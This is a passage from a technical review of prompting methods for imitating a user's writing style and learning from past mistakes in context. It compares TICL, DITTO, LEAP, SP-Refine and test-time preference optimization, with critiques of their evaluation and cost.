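The comparison between TICL and DITTO is not a fair test of prompting against training, because DITTO ran on Mistral 7B, while TICL ran on two of the leading commercial models of 2024. With a few-shot prompt containing only the author's texts, GPT-4o already beat DITTO 76.5% of the time on CCAT, and TICL raised this to 82.5%. Averaged over both models and both collections, few-shot prompts beat DITTO 69.9% of the time and TICL beat it 76.6% of the time. Adding failures and explanations therefore raised the average win rate by less than 7 points over few-shot prompting.

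Even with no information about the author, Claude beat DITTO on CCAT 54% of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen some of these Reuters articles in training, so they base most of their later analysis on CMCC. It is also possible that the judge favored Claude because a 2024 commercial model writes better news copy than a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The judge was instructed to mark down odd or incoherent text, which small models produce more often. However, the researchers discarded DITTO outputs that were repetitive or contained stray formatting before the comparison.

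The obvious remedy would be to run both methods on the same model. Cho and colleagues tried TICL on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini in preliminary experiments, but got poor results because these models kept writing in the style of the failed drafts. Failed drafts in the prompt give the model text to imitate, and a weak model does not reliably act on the label "inconsistent". DITTO avoids this problem because its failed drafts are used in training and are not in the prompt when the model writes. The evidence therefore favours training for small models.

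For large models, the closest evidence is a study of literary imitation, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). In it, 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, competed with language models at imitating 50 well-known authors. Other writers from the same group judged the excerpts without knowing their origin. When the models worked from a prompt with 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style, the judges preferred the human imitation 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the judges preferred the model's text 62% of the time.

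Training can evidently teach a large model something that examples and a description in the prompt did not. But fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts, so it is not an option for Ana, who has only seven emails. The prompts also contained no failed drafts or critiques, and the prompted results pooled three models, while only GPT-4o was fine-tuned.

The choice of judge also favours TICL, because the explanation prompt, the final writing prompt and the judge's instructions all list the same eight elements of style. Over four epochs, TICL therefore corrects the features the judge later checks, and a similar judging step selects the final prompt. The shared list cannot explain the whole difference, because the few-shot prompt also included an instruction to attend to style. However, only TICL received specific corrections under each heading.

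*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) shows how far such an overlap can distort results. In one method tested, a model reads an author's blog posts, writes a style profile and generates new posts from it. The judge also reads the author's posts, extracts five traits and checks whether a text has them. The generated posts had 54% of the traits, while the author's own new posts had 43%. When scored by a separate model trained to recognise authorship, the profile method did no better than an ordinary few-shot prompt. Sawant concludes that the judge was measuring how well the model followed instructions. TICL's wins over real authors could have a similar cause, since a text that matches an author's typical features on all eight points may look more typical than the author's actual text.

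Cho and colleagues relied on GPT-4o as the judge because, in their tests on human texts, it picked the right author's writing 89.5% of the time on CMCC, compared with 85.4% for three human annotators and 78.5% for an automatic measure of style similarity. They then kept only the ten authors in each collection whom the judge identified most reliably, which raised its accuracy to about 97%. This makes the measurements less noisy, but it also selects people with a consistent and recognisable style. The method might work less well for someone whose style varies, such as a person who writes bluntly to colleagues and warmly to clients.

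The judge's accuracy figures come from comparing pairs of human texts, but in the experiment it mostly compared two machine texts or a machine text with a human one. No people rated the outputs, so nobody checked the judge on those comparisons. DITTO's results included ratings by the users whose style the model was imitating, who might know better than GPT-4o or a hired annotator whether an email sounds like them.

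The judge was also designed to ignore content, so an article could win on style and still be unusable. For example, when GPT-4o with TICL had to continue a CCAT article about oil in Chad from its first sentence, it quoted a finance minister, though the task supplied no such quotation.

The comparison between TICL and few-shot prompts remains credible because both use the same model, user's texts and judge. The remaining doubts are about the shared criteria and the selection of prompts. On CMCC, adding failures with explanations raised the win rate against the real author by 10 points for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude. On CCAT, the gains were 2.5 and 3.5 points. So Ana could reasonably expect TICL to work better than pasting her emails into the prompt of a strong model. It is unknown whether TICL would beat training that model on the same seven emails.

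### When the verdict is wrong

DITTO treats every draft as worse than the user's text, even when the draft is good. TICL's yes/no verdict is meant to fix this by keeping good drafts out of the list of failures. The verdict can still be wrong, either by listing a good draft as a failure or by leaving a bad one out.

The model may store a good draft as a bad one. Ana would have been happy to send a draft that matched her email except for opening with "Morning Tom". But the model compares the draft with the one email she did send and may answer "no" because of the extra word. If it does, the prompt lists "Morning" as a mistake from then on.

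The program may also discard a bad draft because the model approves it. The model could judge the 21-word version above to be short and clear, and answer "yes". The prompt would then never include "unfortunately" or "additionally".

Discarding a bad draft usually does less harm than a mistaken "no", which stays in the prompt because TICL has no step for removing a stored draft. After a discard, the prompt is unchanged, and the program will hold out the same email again in the next epoch. Validation gives some protection against a mistaken "no", since a prompt that has got worse should lose to an earlier version. But going back to that version also loses every useful explanation added since, and with only two validation texts per author, validation may well fail to detect the damage.

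Cho and colleagues do not measure either error or report how often the model answered "yes". The nearest figures come from their tests of GPT-4o as a judge. When it rated single texts from 1 to 5 for similarity to an author's style, it identified the right author only 55.0% of the time on CMCC and 20.0% on CCAT, mainly because it gave most texts the same rating. When it chose between two texts, it was right 89.5% of the time on CMCC and 80.4% on CCAT. The verdict is a different task, because the model sees the author's own text for the same assignment and writes an explanation before it answers, so these figures are not its error rates. But they suggest that a language model is worse at judging one text alone than at comparing two.

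Sawant did test a yes/no verdict, by showing GLM-4 32B a blog post by a known author and a second text and asking whether the same person could have written both. The model answered "yes" for 30% of the author's real posts, 7% of posts by other people, and between 22% and 36% of machine-written posts, depending on how much the generating model knew about the author. It therefore rejected nearly all the posts by other people, but also most of the author's own. If TICL's verdict were as strict, TICL would store most good drafts as failures, and the filter would hardly improve on DITTO's assumption. GPT-4o and Claude may be better judges than GLM-4, and comparing texts on the same subject should be easier, but this would need to be tested.

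Part of the problem is that style is a matter of degree. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out that a yes/no label cannot distinguish a text that meets 65% of a user's preferences from one that meets all of them. TICL at least adds an explanation to a "no", which might contain one small correction or ten, but it adds nothing to a "yes".

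Ana could correct many of these errors by reading the stored explanations (at most 28) and deleting those she disagrees with. Cho and colleagues did not test this.

### What the longer prompt costs

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. As an invented example of how TICL's prompt grows, suppose each of the user's texts and each draft has 600 tokens, each task description has 50 and each explanation has 150.

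- A few-shot prompt with seven examples has 7 × 650 = 4,550 tokens.
- Four epochs over seven texts produce 28 drafts. If the verdict is "no" every time, the stored drafts and explanations add 28 × 750 = 21,000 tokens.
- The finished prompt then has 25,550 tokens, or 5.6 times as many as the few-shot prompt.

If half of the verdicts were "yes", the prompt would have 15,050 tokens. It would also be shorter if an early version did best on validation. For emails as short as Ana's, even a full set of 28 failures would take about 3,000 tokens.

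The prompt only has to be built once. The 28 requests for drafts use increasingly long prompts and total about 363,000 input tokens. The 28 requests for explanations add 35,000, since each needs only the task and the two texts. Together, these requests use about as much input as 16 requests with the finished prompt, not counting the validation tests.

Prompt caching reduces the cost of using the finished prompt. The provider keeps the results of processing a block of text and charges less when a later request begins with the same block. Only the final task in TICL's prompt changes between requests, so nearly all of the prompt can come from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a request costs as much as 2,605 ordinary tokens instead of 25,600. That is less than a few-shot prompt costs without caching, but about five times the 505 tokens it would cost with caching.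 Caching helps less during the building of the prompt, because each stored failure changes it. It may also do little for someone who writes one email a day, since providers keep cached text only for a limited time.

Cho and colleagues mention caching without giving figures and acknowledge that TICL costs more per request than a fine-tuned model. A model trained with DITTO would need only the 50-token task in its prompt, but the provider would have to pay for training and for storing an adapter.

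Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, object that methods like TICL rely on a model judge and require repeated calls to the model, which makes them too slow for real-time use. The point about speed is true of building the prompt, but the finished prompt takes only one call per email. They tested how well models could imitate about 400 ordinary people from five texts each, judging the results with trained authorship classifiers, measures of style and a detector of machine-written text. The models could partly imitate emails and news articles but struggled with blogs and forum posts, and adding more examples helped little. A method that adds something other than examples might do better, but they didn't test TICL because of the repeated calls it requires.

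### Related methods and successors on newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of TICL on models from 2026. But several other methods use parts of it, and some of them are relevant to the questions that Cho and colleagues left open.

One such question was whether the explanations need the failed drafts beside them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' method, PROSE, keeps only a written description of the user's preferences and drops the drafts. The model writes a draft, compares it with the user's text, revises the description and drafts again, for up to five rounds. It then splits the description into separate claims, such as "uses emojis", checks each against the user's other texts and deletes those the texts don't support. TICL has no such check, so a conclusion drawn from a single email can stay in Ana's prompt even if her other six contradict it.

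Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on invented users, played by GPT-4o, each with a fixed list of preferences. They scored results on a scale from 0% (no knowledge of the user) to 100% (knowing the list). Here too, comparing a failed draft with a reference helped. Showing the model its own draft next to the user's text improved results by 3.8 points over showing the user's text alone. Repeating the comparison helped more, with several rounds of revision adding 7.8 points and a fresh draft for each round adding another 3.2. Checking the claims added less than 2.

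The descriptions used about a tenth as many prompt tokens as the example texts, but on average across four models they were less effective, and using both worked best. Sixteen people who compared outputs preferred the combination to examples alone 69.4% of the time. The test gave written descriptions an advantage because each invented user's preferences, unlike Ana's, were a list of words to begin with.

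*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports a similar experiment with real people. Thirty participants each edited ten GPT-4o summaries to suit a particular audience. For one group, the model saw the participant's last five edits as pairs of original and edited text. For another, the model kept a running list of what each edit showed about the participant's preferences. A third group got no personalisation. Only the group with the written list received drafts that needed significantly less editing by the end.

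This agrees with Cho and colleagues' finding that failed drafts do little without explanations. But the group with the list had only eight people, who mostly just cut sentences, and the researchers hesitate to call the method better. They also found a case where GPT-4o correctly noted that a user had shortened the text a lot, but the note gave no lengths, and later drafts were no shorter. TICL's explanation prompt should help to avoid this because it asks for specific edits, and an edit like "cut from 21 words to about 11" gives the model a target length.

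Another method in Sawant's tests used other people's writing in place of the model's own failures. It put texts by three other people in the prompt, labelled as styles to avoid, along with statistics such as average sentence length. As measured by the trained authorship model, the resulting posts were no closer to the target author than those from an ordinary few-shot prompt. This fits with the harm from swapping TICL's finished prompts, since it doesn't help a model much to be told to avoid mistakes it was not going to make.

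Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) present SP-Refine, the closest successor to TICL on 2026 models, in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*. They tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano on abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. The model reads four of the user's texts and fills in a profile with 28 aspects of style, quoting evidence and listing habits to avoid. It then writes a draft, revises it against the profile, scores the result and revises the weakest points. Unlike in TICL, the model critiques the text the user has asked for, so there is no reference to compare it with.

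SP-Refine beat a standard prompt containing the same four texts in 25 of 27 comparisons of word overlap with what the user actually wrote. A single request that told the model to study the user's style silently, write a draft and check it against the texts did nearly as well, and for DeepSeek it usually did better on these measures, so most of the benefit did not come from the profile or the revisions. When the model had only the profile, without the texts, it did worse in all 27 comparisons.

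That request is a stronger baseline than the few-shot prompts TICL was compared with, and it takes one call. Newer models asked to check their own drafts against the user's texts may already get much of the benefit that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet got from TICL's stored explanations, but nobody has tested this.

Patel and colleagues also let the model see the user's real text while revising. For DeepSeek and Grok, this revision step raised word overlap by 0.07 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the real text, the same step changed it by at most 0.014. Some of the improvement was copying, since 57% of DeepSeek's revised abstracts shared a run of eight words with the real one that appeared nowhere else in the prompt, compared with 13% of its first drafts. TICL avoids this problem by showing the model reference texts when it explains old failures, then testing it on new tasks whose references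 it has never seen.

*Sparse Personalized Text Generation with Multi-Trajectory Reasoning* (Ni, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for users with very few texts. It retrieves writing from people with a similar style and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to combine that writing with material on the topic. For Ana, this would mean using emails from other blunt writers. TICL needs only her own texts, which is better for privacy, but it can only correct mistakes the model makes when it tries to rewrite her seven emails.

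## Mistakes in reasoning prompts, with and without explanations

In Cho and colleagues' tests on writing style, failed drafts in the prompt helped little unless they came with explanations. Experiments on reasoning tasks give conflicting evidence on whether this holds for other kinds of mistakes. LEAP puts written lessons in the prompt without the mistakes they came from, and its developers consider the lessons essential. A later experiment on mathematics found that models usually did better when the prompt showed the mistakes without explanations. Both studies start from correct solutions, so unlike self-critique without a reference, neither depends on a model noticing its own errors.

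### LEAP: lessons without the mistakes

*In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LEAP, short for Learning Principles. The method starts from a few-shot prompt of worked examples, usually three.

1. The model attempts each example's question 15 times without seeing any solutions. Random sampling makes the attempts differ.
2. A program compares the final answers with the correct one and keeps the wrong attempts.
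3. For each wrong attempt, the model sees its own reasoning beside the correct reasoning. It explains what went wrong and states a general lesson.
4. The model condenses all the lessons into about five principles.
5. The principles go in front of the original few-shot prompt, which the model then uses for every new question.

In one example, the model gave the logarithm of 9 to the base 1/3 as 2 instead of −2. The principle drawn from this mistake contained the definition of a logarithm and advice to calculate powers of the base accurately. With this principle in the prompt, the model correctly gave the logarithm of 125√5 to the base √5 as 7, whereas it had answered 7/2 with the ordinary few-shot prompt.

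The first four steps happen once per task and take about 34 requests to the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OPRO, which repeatedly rewrites an instruction, needs 1,500 to 27,000 requests.

They also tested a version that skips step 4 and puts the full list of lessons in the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models on four tests. HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, DROP has questions about a passage, often requiring arithmetic, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MATH has competition problems.

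| Test | Model | Few-shot prompt | With full list of lessons | With about five principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4 | 36.35 | 39.30 | 39.65 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini Pro | 28.25 | 23.70 | 25.50 |
| DROP | GPT-4 | 72.05 | 79.55 | 78.60 |
| DROP | GPT-4-turbo | 83.40 | 83.60 | 80.00 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.4 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| GSM8K | Claude-2 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
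| MATH | GPT-4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.0 |

GPT-4's gain of 7.5 points on DROP is the largest, and with 2,000 test questions it is very unlikely to be luck. But the newer GPT-4-turbo scored higher without lessons than GPT-4 did with them, and it gained almost nothing from them. On GSM8K, the largest gain by any model was one point, which is 13 of the 1,319 questions and could easily be chance.

The lessons sometimes hurt performance. Gemini Pro lost 4.55 points on HotpotQA with the full list of lessons and 2.75 with the condensed one. Zhang and colleagues read its lessons and thought they were correct, but wordy, repetitive and too closely tied to the examples they came from.

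Open models did not benefit either. Llama-2-70B scored 52.5% on GSM8K with a few-shot prompt, 50.6% with its own full list of lessons and 47.0% with its own condensed principles. With lessons written by GPT-4, it still scored below the few-shot result, at 49.8% and 51.0%. The researchers found that open models could write useful principles but did not follow them when answering. Similarly, the small models that Cho and colleagues tested kept imitating drafts marked as bad.

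Zhang and colleagues also tested 42 combinations of model and task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. At least one of LEAP's two versions beat the few-shot prompt in 37 of them, but having two versions gives LEAP two chances to win. If the lessons did nothing and the scores differed only by luck, at least one version would still win in about two-thirds of the combinations (28), and both would win in about a third (14). Both won in 24, so the lessons probably did help on these tasks, although the researchers had selected tasks with the most meaningful differences.

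The final prompt never includes the wrong attempts, so these results can't show whether lessons work better than the mistakes themselves. The argument that lessons are the "key ingredient" rests on an attempt to reproduce contrastive chain-of-thought, an earlier method that shows wrong reasoning without explaining it. Its reported gains disappeared when Zhang and colleagues improved the code that extracts the final answer from the model's output. But that method creates wrong answers by shuffling the numbers and equations in correct ones. Nobody would make such mistakes, and a model may have little to learn from them.

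### Mistakes without the explanations

Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, used real mistakes and tested the explanations separately. They gave models eight solved examples in one of three forms:

- the question and a correct step-by-step answer
- the question, a wrong answer and the correct answer
- the question, a wrong answer, an explanation of the error and the correct answer

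One question is how many calories are in a box of four bags, with 20 cookies per bag and 20 calories per cookie. The wrong answer is 100, from dividing the 400 calories in a bag by four. The correct answer is 1,600, from multiplying 80 cookies by 20 calories. The explanation is that the wrong answer uses division where it should use multiplication.

The researchers tested seven models on four mathematics datasets: GSM8K, ASDiv, AQuA and PRM800K. On each dataset, the models had to solve new questions, correct wrong answers and judge whether an answer was right. On PRM800K, they also had to judge individual steps. This gave 91 combinations of model, dataset and task. Prompts that showed wrong answers without explanations did better than prompts that included the explanations in 88% of the combinations, and better than prompts with only correct answers in 85%.

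The size of the advantage varied by task. Leaving out the explanations improved the score for judging answers by 6.2 points on average, and accuracy at correcting wrong answers by 2.2 points. For solving new questions, the most practical of the tasks, these are the average accuracies of the seven models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Dataset | Correct answers only | Wrong and correct answers | Wrong answers, explanations and correct answers |
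|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| ASDiv | 82.3 | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| AQuA | 36.6 | 39.0 | 36.2 |
| PRM800K | 29.9 | 30.4 | 29.3 |
| Average | 55.1 | 56.7 | 54.8 |

Adding wrong answers raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, nearly all of it on GSM8K and AQuA. Adding explanations as well eliminated the gain.

Including wrong answers also makes the prompt longer, which might help by itself. To control for this, Alazraki and colleagues added six more correct examples to the mistake-free prompt, making the two prompts about equally long. The prompt with eight questions, each with a wrong and a correct answer, still did better than the one with 14 correctly answered questions in over 80% of cases.

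The prompts with explanations were the longest, and the researchers did not control for this by testing filler text of the same length. We therefore don't know whether the explanations hurt performance because of their content or because of the added length.

The 88% is also based on less evidence than 91 comparisons would normally provide. For each dataset, the researchers took the first eight wrong answers they found and used the same eight for every model. The five repeated runs only averaged out small variations in the models' outputs. If GPT-4 happened to write unhelpful explanations for one dataset, all seven models would have scored lower on it.

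The choice of examples can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Dhaini and colleagues tested six examples with self-written explanations, chosen either at random or because they scored well on a measure of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. On GSM8K, switching from the random examples to the faithful ones raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 55% to 92% and lowered that of Mistral 7B from 49% to 8%. An average difference of two points from four sets of examples is therefore weak evidence, even if it is quite consistent across models.

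Alazraki and colleagues then checked whether models could explain errors without having seen example explanations. In the judging task, each model had to write a rationale before deciding whether an answer was right. Four expert annotators rated 300 of these rationales as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2). The average score was 0.68 when the prompt contained only correct answers, 0.98 when it also contained wrong ones, and 1.01 when it contained explanations of the errors too.

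One of the wrong answers introduced a variable x for the number of fish in an aquarium but never calculated its value. A model given only correct examples approved the answer and reported its result as 14 fish, a number that wasn't in the answer. The correct number is 7. Models given examples of mistakes, with or without explanations, identified the calculation as unfinished.

These ratings support the claim that models can work out for themselves what is wrong with an answer. The example explanations were unnecessary, at least for producing rationales that people considered fair. But the models wrote out their reasoning about errors in this task whichever prompt they had, so the ratings do not show that a model can do without such reasoning.

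### Corrections that make a classifier worse

Including real mistakes beside correct answers in a prompt does not always help. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested this on 17 text classification datasets, where the model chooses a label such as "positive" or "negative". They used four models with six to eight billion parameters, and gave eight examples in each prompt.

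The model first labels each of the eight examples, with the other seven as its few-shot prompt. A program then builds a new prompt that shows each text with the model's label and the correct one. For instance, if the model labels "Oh, great, another Monday" as positive, the prompt shows that label next to the correct one, negative. Finally, the model receives a new text and its own first guess, and must give the correct label.

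The researchers varied how many of the eight examples contained a mistake. The method matched ordinary few-shot prompting when none did. It was significantly worse when a quarter of them did, and it kept getting worse as that share rose. Preliminary tests with a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confuse the model. A possible, more specific explanation is that the model learns to change its first label, since that is the simplest pattern in the prompt if all eight examples do so. On a task with two labels, a model whose first guess is right 80% of the time would drop to 20% accuracy if it always followed this pattern. A prompt without mistakes teaches the model to keep its first label, which leaves its accuracy unchanged.

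Alazraki and colleagues' correction task would not reveal this problem, because every answer the models had to correct was wrong and changing it was always the right choice. Their solving task would not reveal it either, because the model starts from a new question and has no earlier answer to change.

A wrong label also contains much less information than a wrong calculation. The labels "positive" and "negative" do not show that the model missed the sarcasm about Monday. An explanation could show this, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense did not test explanations. They found that hard examples, which a model had got wrong, were no more useful than easy ones in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

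Showing a model failed reasoning can also do harm. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The models' new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor a model's successful check of its own work was enough to remove the effect. Alazraki and colleagues' prompts always follow a wrong answer with a correct answer to the same question, which may be why their models were not pulled towards the mistakes. LEAP avoids the risk by leaving the failed attempts out.

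### Analysing good and bad answers before writing

Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, tested pairs and explanations separately and together. The prompt contains a question with a good answer and a bad answer. The model describes how the two differ before it answers a new question. The bad answer can come from a person or from the model itself.

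In one variant, the model sees the pair but writes no analysis. In another, it writes an analysis, then answers with only that analysis in its prompt. The full method keeps both the pair and the analysis in the prompt. The table gives GPT-4's results when the bad answers were its own, compared with an ordinary few-shot prompt containing two questions with good answers.

| Task | Two good answers | One pair | Analysis only | Pair and analysis |
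|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny answers | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.841 | 0.857 |
| Concise answers | 0.880 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| British English | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Popular Reddit replies | 0.590 | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.670 |
| Sentences containing five given words | 0.900 | 0.923 | 0.903 | 0.943 |

The three style scores measure similarity to a reference answer, the Reddit score comes from a model judge, and the last row is the share of sentences that contained all five words. Combining the pair and the analysis worked best on four of the five tasks. Gao and Das think the two complement each other, because an analysis generalises better but can be vague, while a pair shows exactly what to do and what to avoid.

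These results are closer to those for writing style than for mathematics, even on the word task, where success is objective. But the model wrote its analysis just before answering, so it also had more text in which to reason, whereas in Alazraki and colleagues' experiment the explanations were a fixed part of the prompt. The evaluation is also limited because the styles were artificial, each prompt contained only one pair, and the similarity scores differ by only a few hundredths.

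### Whose mistakes and whose explanations

No published experiment seems to have prompted a model with its own failures, with and without its own critiques of them, on both mathematics and writing style. The explanations for the disagreement are therefore hypotheses, though some newer experiments are relevant to them.

The two studies differ most obviously in where the mistakes and explanations came from. Cho and colleagues had models explain their own failed drafts. Alazraki and colleagues took mistakes from older Llama models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and had GPT-4 write the explanations, so their experiment did not test a model's critiques of its own failures. The models they tested may not have been prone to the same mistakes.

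Who wrote the explanations probably doesn't account for the difference. Cho and colleagues found no significant change when GPT-4o and Claude explained each other's drafts. In Dhaini and colleagues' experiment, explanations by GPT-4o-mini were usually more helpful than self-written ones. Llama-2-70B did no better with its own LEAP lessons than with GPT-4's. In Alazraki and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 wrote the explanations, which should have made them more helpful, if anything.

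There is a stronger case that the source of the mistakes matters. Zhao and Yu (2026) tested this in *The Value of Being Wrong* with models that answer questions about images. Their method, SMILE, runs a model on a collection of labelled images and stores the ones it gets wrong. The model then guesses an answer for a new image. A program finds stored images on which the model made a similar wrong guess and adds them to the prompt with their correct answers. The prompt calls them tricky examples but does not explain the errors.

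For one 7-billion-parameter model, adding these examples to a prompt that already contained visually similar ones raised accuracy from 43.2% to 47.8% on open questions and from 81.2% to 82.6% on identifying bird species. Zhao and Yu then replaced each model's stored mistakes with those of four other models, which worked nearly as well. On average, accuracy rose by about 0.2 points for birds and fell by about 0.7 points for open questions.

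This seems to contradict Cho and colleagues, whose finished prompts worked poorly on another model. But SMILE uses the current model's guess to select from the stored mistakes, so it can pick those that this model is likely to make. A finished TICL prompt contains the same mistakes for every task. The two results are compatible if a mistake's usefulness depends on whether the current model would make it, regardless of which model made it first. Gao and Das give a similar explanation for why a model's own outputs worked about as well as low-rated human replies. People may have voted against a reply for being rude, which a chatbot rarely needs to be warned about.

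### What the pair already shows

Another hypothesis is that an explanation adds little when the error is obvious from the two answers. In the cookie problem, a model can see that one answer divides by four while the other multiplies. Ana's email and the padded draft differ in many ways, so an explanation helps by showing which differences matter.

Research on regular expressions, which are patterns that specify which strings of characters to accept, gives this some support. A counterexample is a string that a proposed pattern wrongly accepts or rejects. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) concludes that counterexamples are the main source of improvement on regular-expression tasks. On the harder of its two datasets, the model sometimes did as well or better without the step in which it reflects on its failure.

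Gao and Das's results fit the hypothesis less well. A missing word is easy to see, yet the analysis raised GPT-4's success rate on the word task from 92.3% to 94.3%. The reasons for a Reddit reply's popularity are far from obvious, but the analysis didn't improve GPT-4's score on that task. The results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) fit the hypothesis better. The analysis raised its success rate on the word task by only 0.6 points, but raised its Reddit score from 0.659 to 0.701.

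Explanations may also have been redundant because the correct answers in Alazraki and colleagues' prompts already contained complete reasoning. In Dhaini and colleagues' experiment, where the examples without explanations gave only final answers, GPT-4o-mini's explanations did help on GSM8K. They may have helped only by supplying the missing reasoning, since asking the models to reason step by step, without any examples, raised accuracy by another four points.

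How an explanation is written matters too. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a method that sorts a model's failures into categories and writes guidance for each, including practical advice and examples of correct and incorrect work. When the researchers replaced this guidance with bare descriptions of the errors, performance fell on both datasets. Shortening it to one or two lines per category also lowered performance. Alazraki and colleagues' explanations identified the error in one answer, while in LEAP the model is asked for a general lesson, so the two experiments tested different kinds of text as well as different combinations.

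### How often the mistake comes back

A lesson can only help on questions where the model would otherwise fail, but it is in the prompt for every question. Let $p$ be the share of questions the model gets wrong without the lesson. Suppose the lesson fixes a share $f$ of these and spoils a share $h$ of the others. The change in accuracy is then

$$p f - (1 - p)\,h$$

GPT-4 got 6.4% of GSM8K questions wrong with a few-shot prompt. If the lessons fixed a third of those errors, accuracy would rise by only 2.1 points, and the gain would disappear if the lessons also led GPT-4 to miss 2.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. On DROP, GPT-4 got about 28% wrong. Fixing a third of those errors would add 9.3 points, and GPT-4 would have to miss almost 13% of the questions it had answered correctly to cancel that gain. This may be one reason LEAP helped GPT-4 much more on DROP than on GSM8K.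 It can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5-turbo got even more of the DROP questions wrong and gained almost nothing.

*Sentry* (2026) reports the same trade-off in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Several methods select lessons from past failures before a task begins and keep them in the prompt throughout. On average, these lessons did more harm when the failure they addressed was absent than good when it occurred. *Sentry* therefore shows the model a lesson only after diagnosing the matching failure during the task.

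Style may be different because a model repeats its habits. GPT-4o tends to write "additionally" whatever the subject, so a warning against it could improve almost every email Ana sends. But a warning about dividing calories by bags is relevant to few other problems. If so, the explanations in Cho and colleagues' experiment would have had a larger $p$ than those in Alazraki and colleagues', regardless of who wrote them or how obvious the errors were.

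SMILE provides the most direct evidence that relevance matters. When Zhao and Yu chose the past mistakes at random instead of matching them to the model's current guess, the gain on open questions disappeared, and accuracy was 42.9%.

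## Test-time preference optimization: written advice from scored answers

In Zhao and Yu's experiment, past mistakes helped a model only when they resembled the mistake it was about to make. Test-time preference optimization (TPO) makes the resemblance as close as possible, because the only failures in the prompt are answers the model has just written to the same question. Li, Hu and colleagues proposed it in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) as an alternative to preference training. "Test time" is when a trained model is in use. TPO needs no reference output, but it needs a reward model to identify the better answers.

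### One round

For each question, TPO goes through these steps:

1. The model writes five answers.
2. The reward model scores them, and a program stores the answers with their scores.
3. The program picks the stored answers with the highest and the lowest score.
4. The model compares the two in words and explains why one is better.
5. The model turns this comparison into advice for improving the better answer.
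6. The model follows the advice to write five new answers, which the reward model scores and the program stores.

Steps 3 to 6 make up one round. After two rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring of the 15 answers. By then the model has handled 19 requests, five for the initial answers and seven in each round (one comparison, one piece of advice and five new answers).

Li and colleagues also used the first three steps to make preference pairs for DPO. They had a model answer each training question five times and used a reward model to find the best and worst answers. DPO uses such a pair to change the weights, while TPO uses it to write text that is added to the model's input. In the paper's notation, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is $p(y \mid \phi; \theta, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\phi$ for the added text. The paper calls the comparison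 a "textual loss" and the advice a "textual gradient" by analogy with training, but TPO doesn't calculate a gradient.

One of the test questions was how to get water in the desert. The worst answer was a single sentence about digging a hole or collecting dew. The best listed five methods, including wells and fog nets. In its comparison, the model called the short answer oversimplified and praised the long one for its detail. It advised adding real examples, the limits of each method, practical tips and sources.

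The new answer mentions Bedouin wells and fog harvesting in the Atacama Desert, but it cites no sources and includes no more about limits than the old one. It also recommends water-efficient appliances, which are of no use to someone lost in a desert. It is about 420 words long, up from about 250. According to the comparison, the good answer was better than the bad one because it had more detail, so the advice was to add detail.

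### Results against preference-trained versions

The main experiment started from a version of Llama-3.1-70B with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Li and colleagues call it "unaligned", though it could already follow instructions. They compared it with two preference-trained models built on the same base. One was their own DPO version, trained on about 64,000 examples with the same reward model that TPO used. The other was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the developer's official version.

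AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. MATH-500 consists of competition math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
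|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| With TPO, two rounds of 5 answers | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| With TPO, five rounds of 20 answers | 37.8 | 55.7 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
| DPO version | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| Official Instruct version | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |

With two rounds of TPO, the model beat its DPO version on every test. It also beat the official version on every measure here except the length-adjusted win rate, where it scored higher only with the larger setting.

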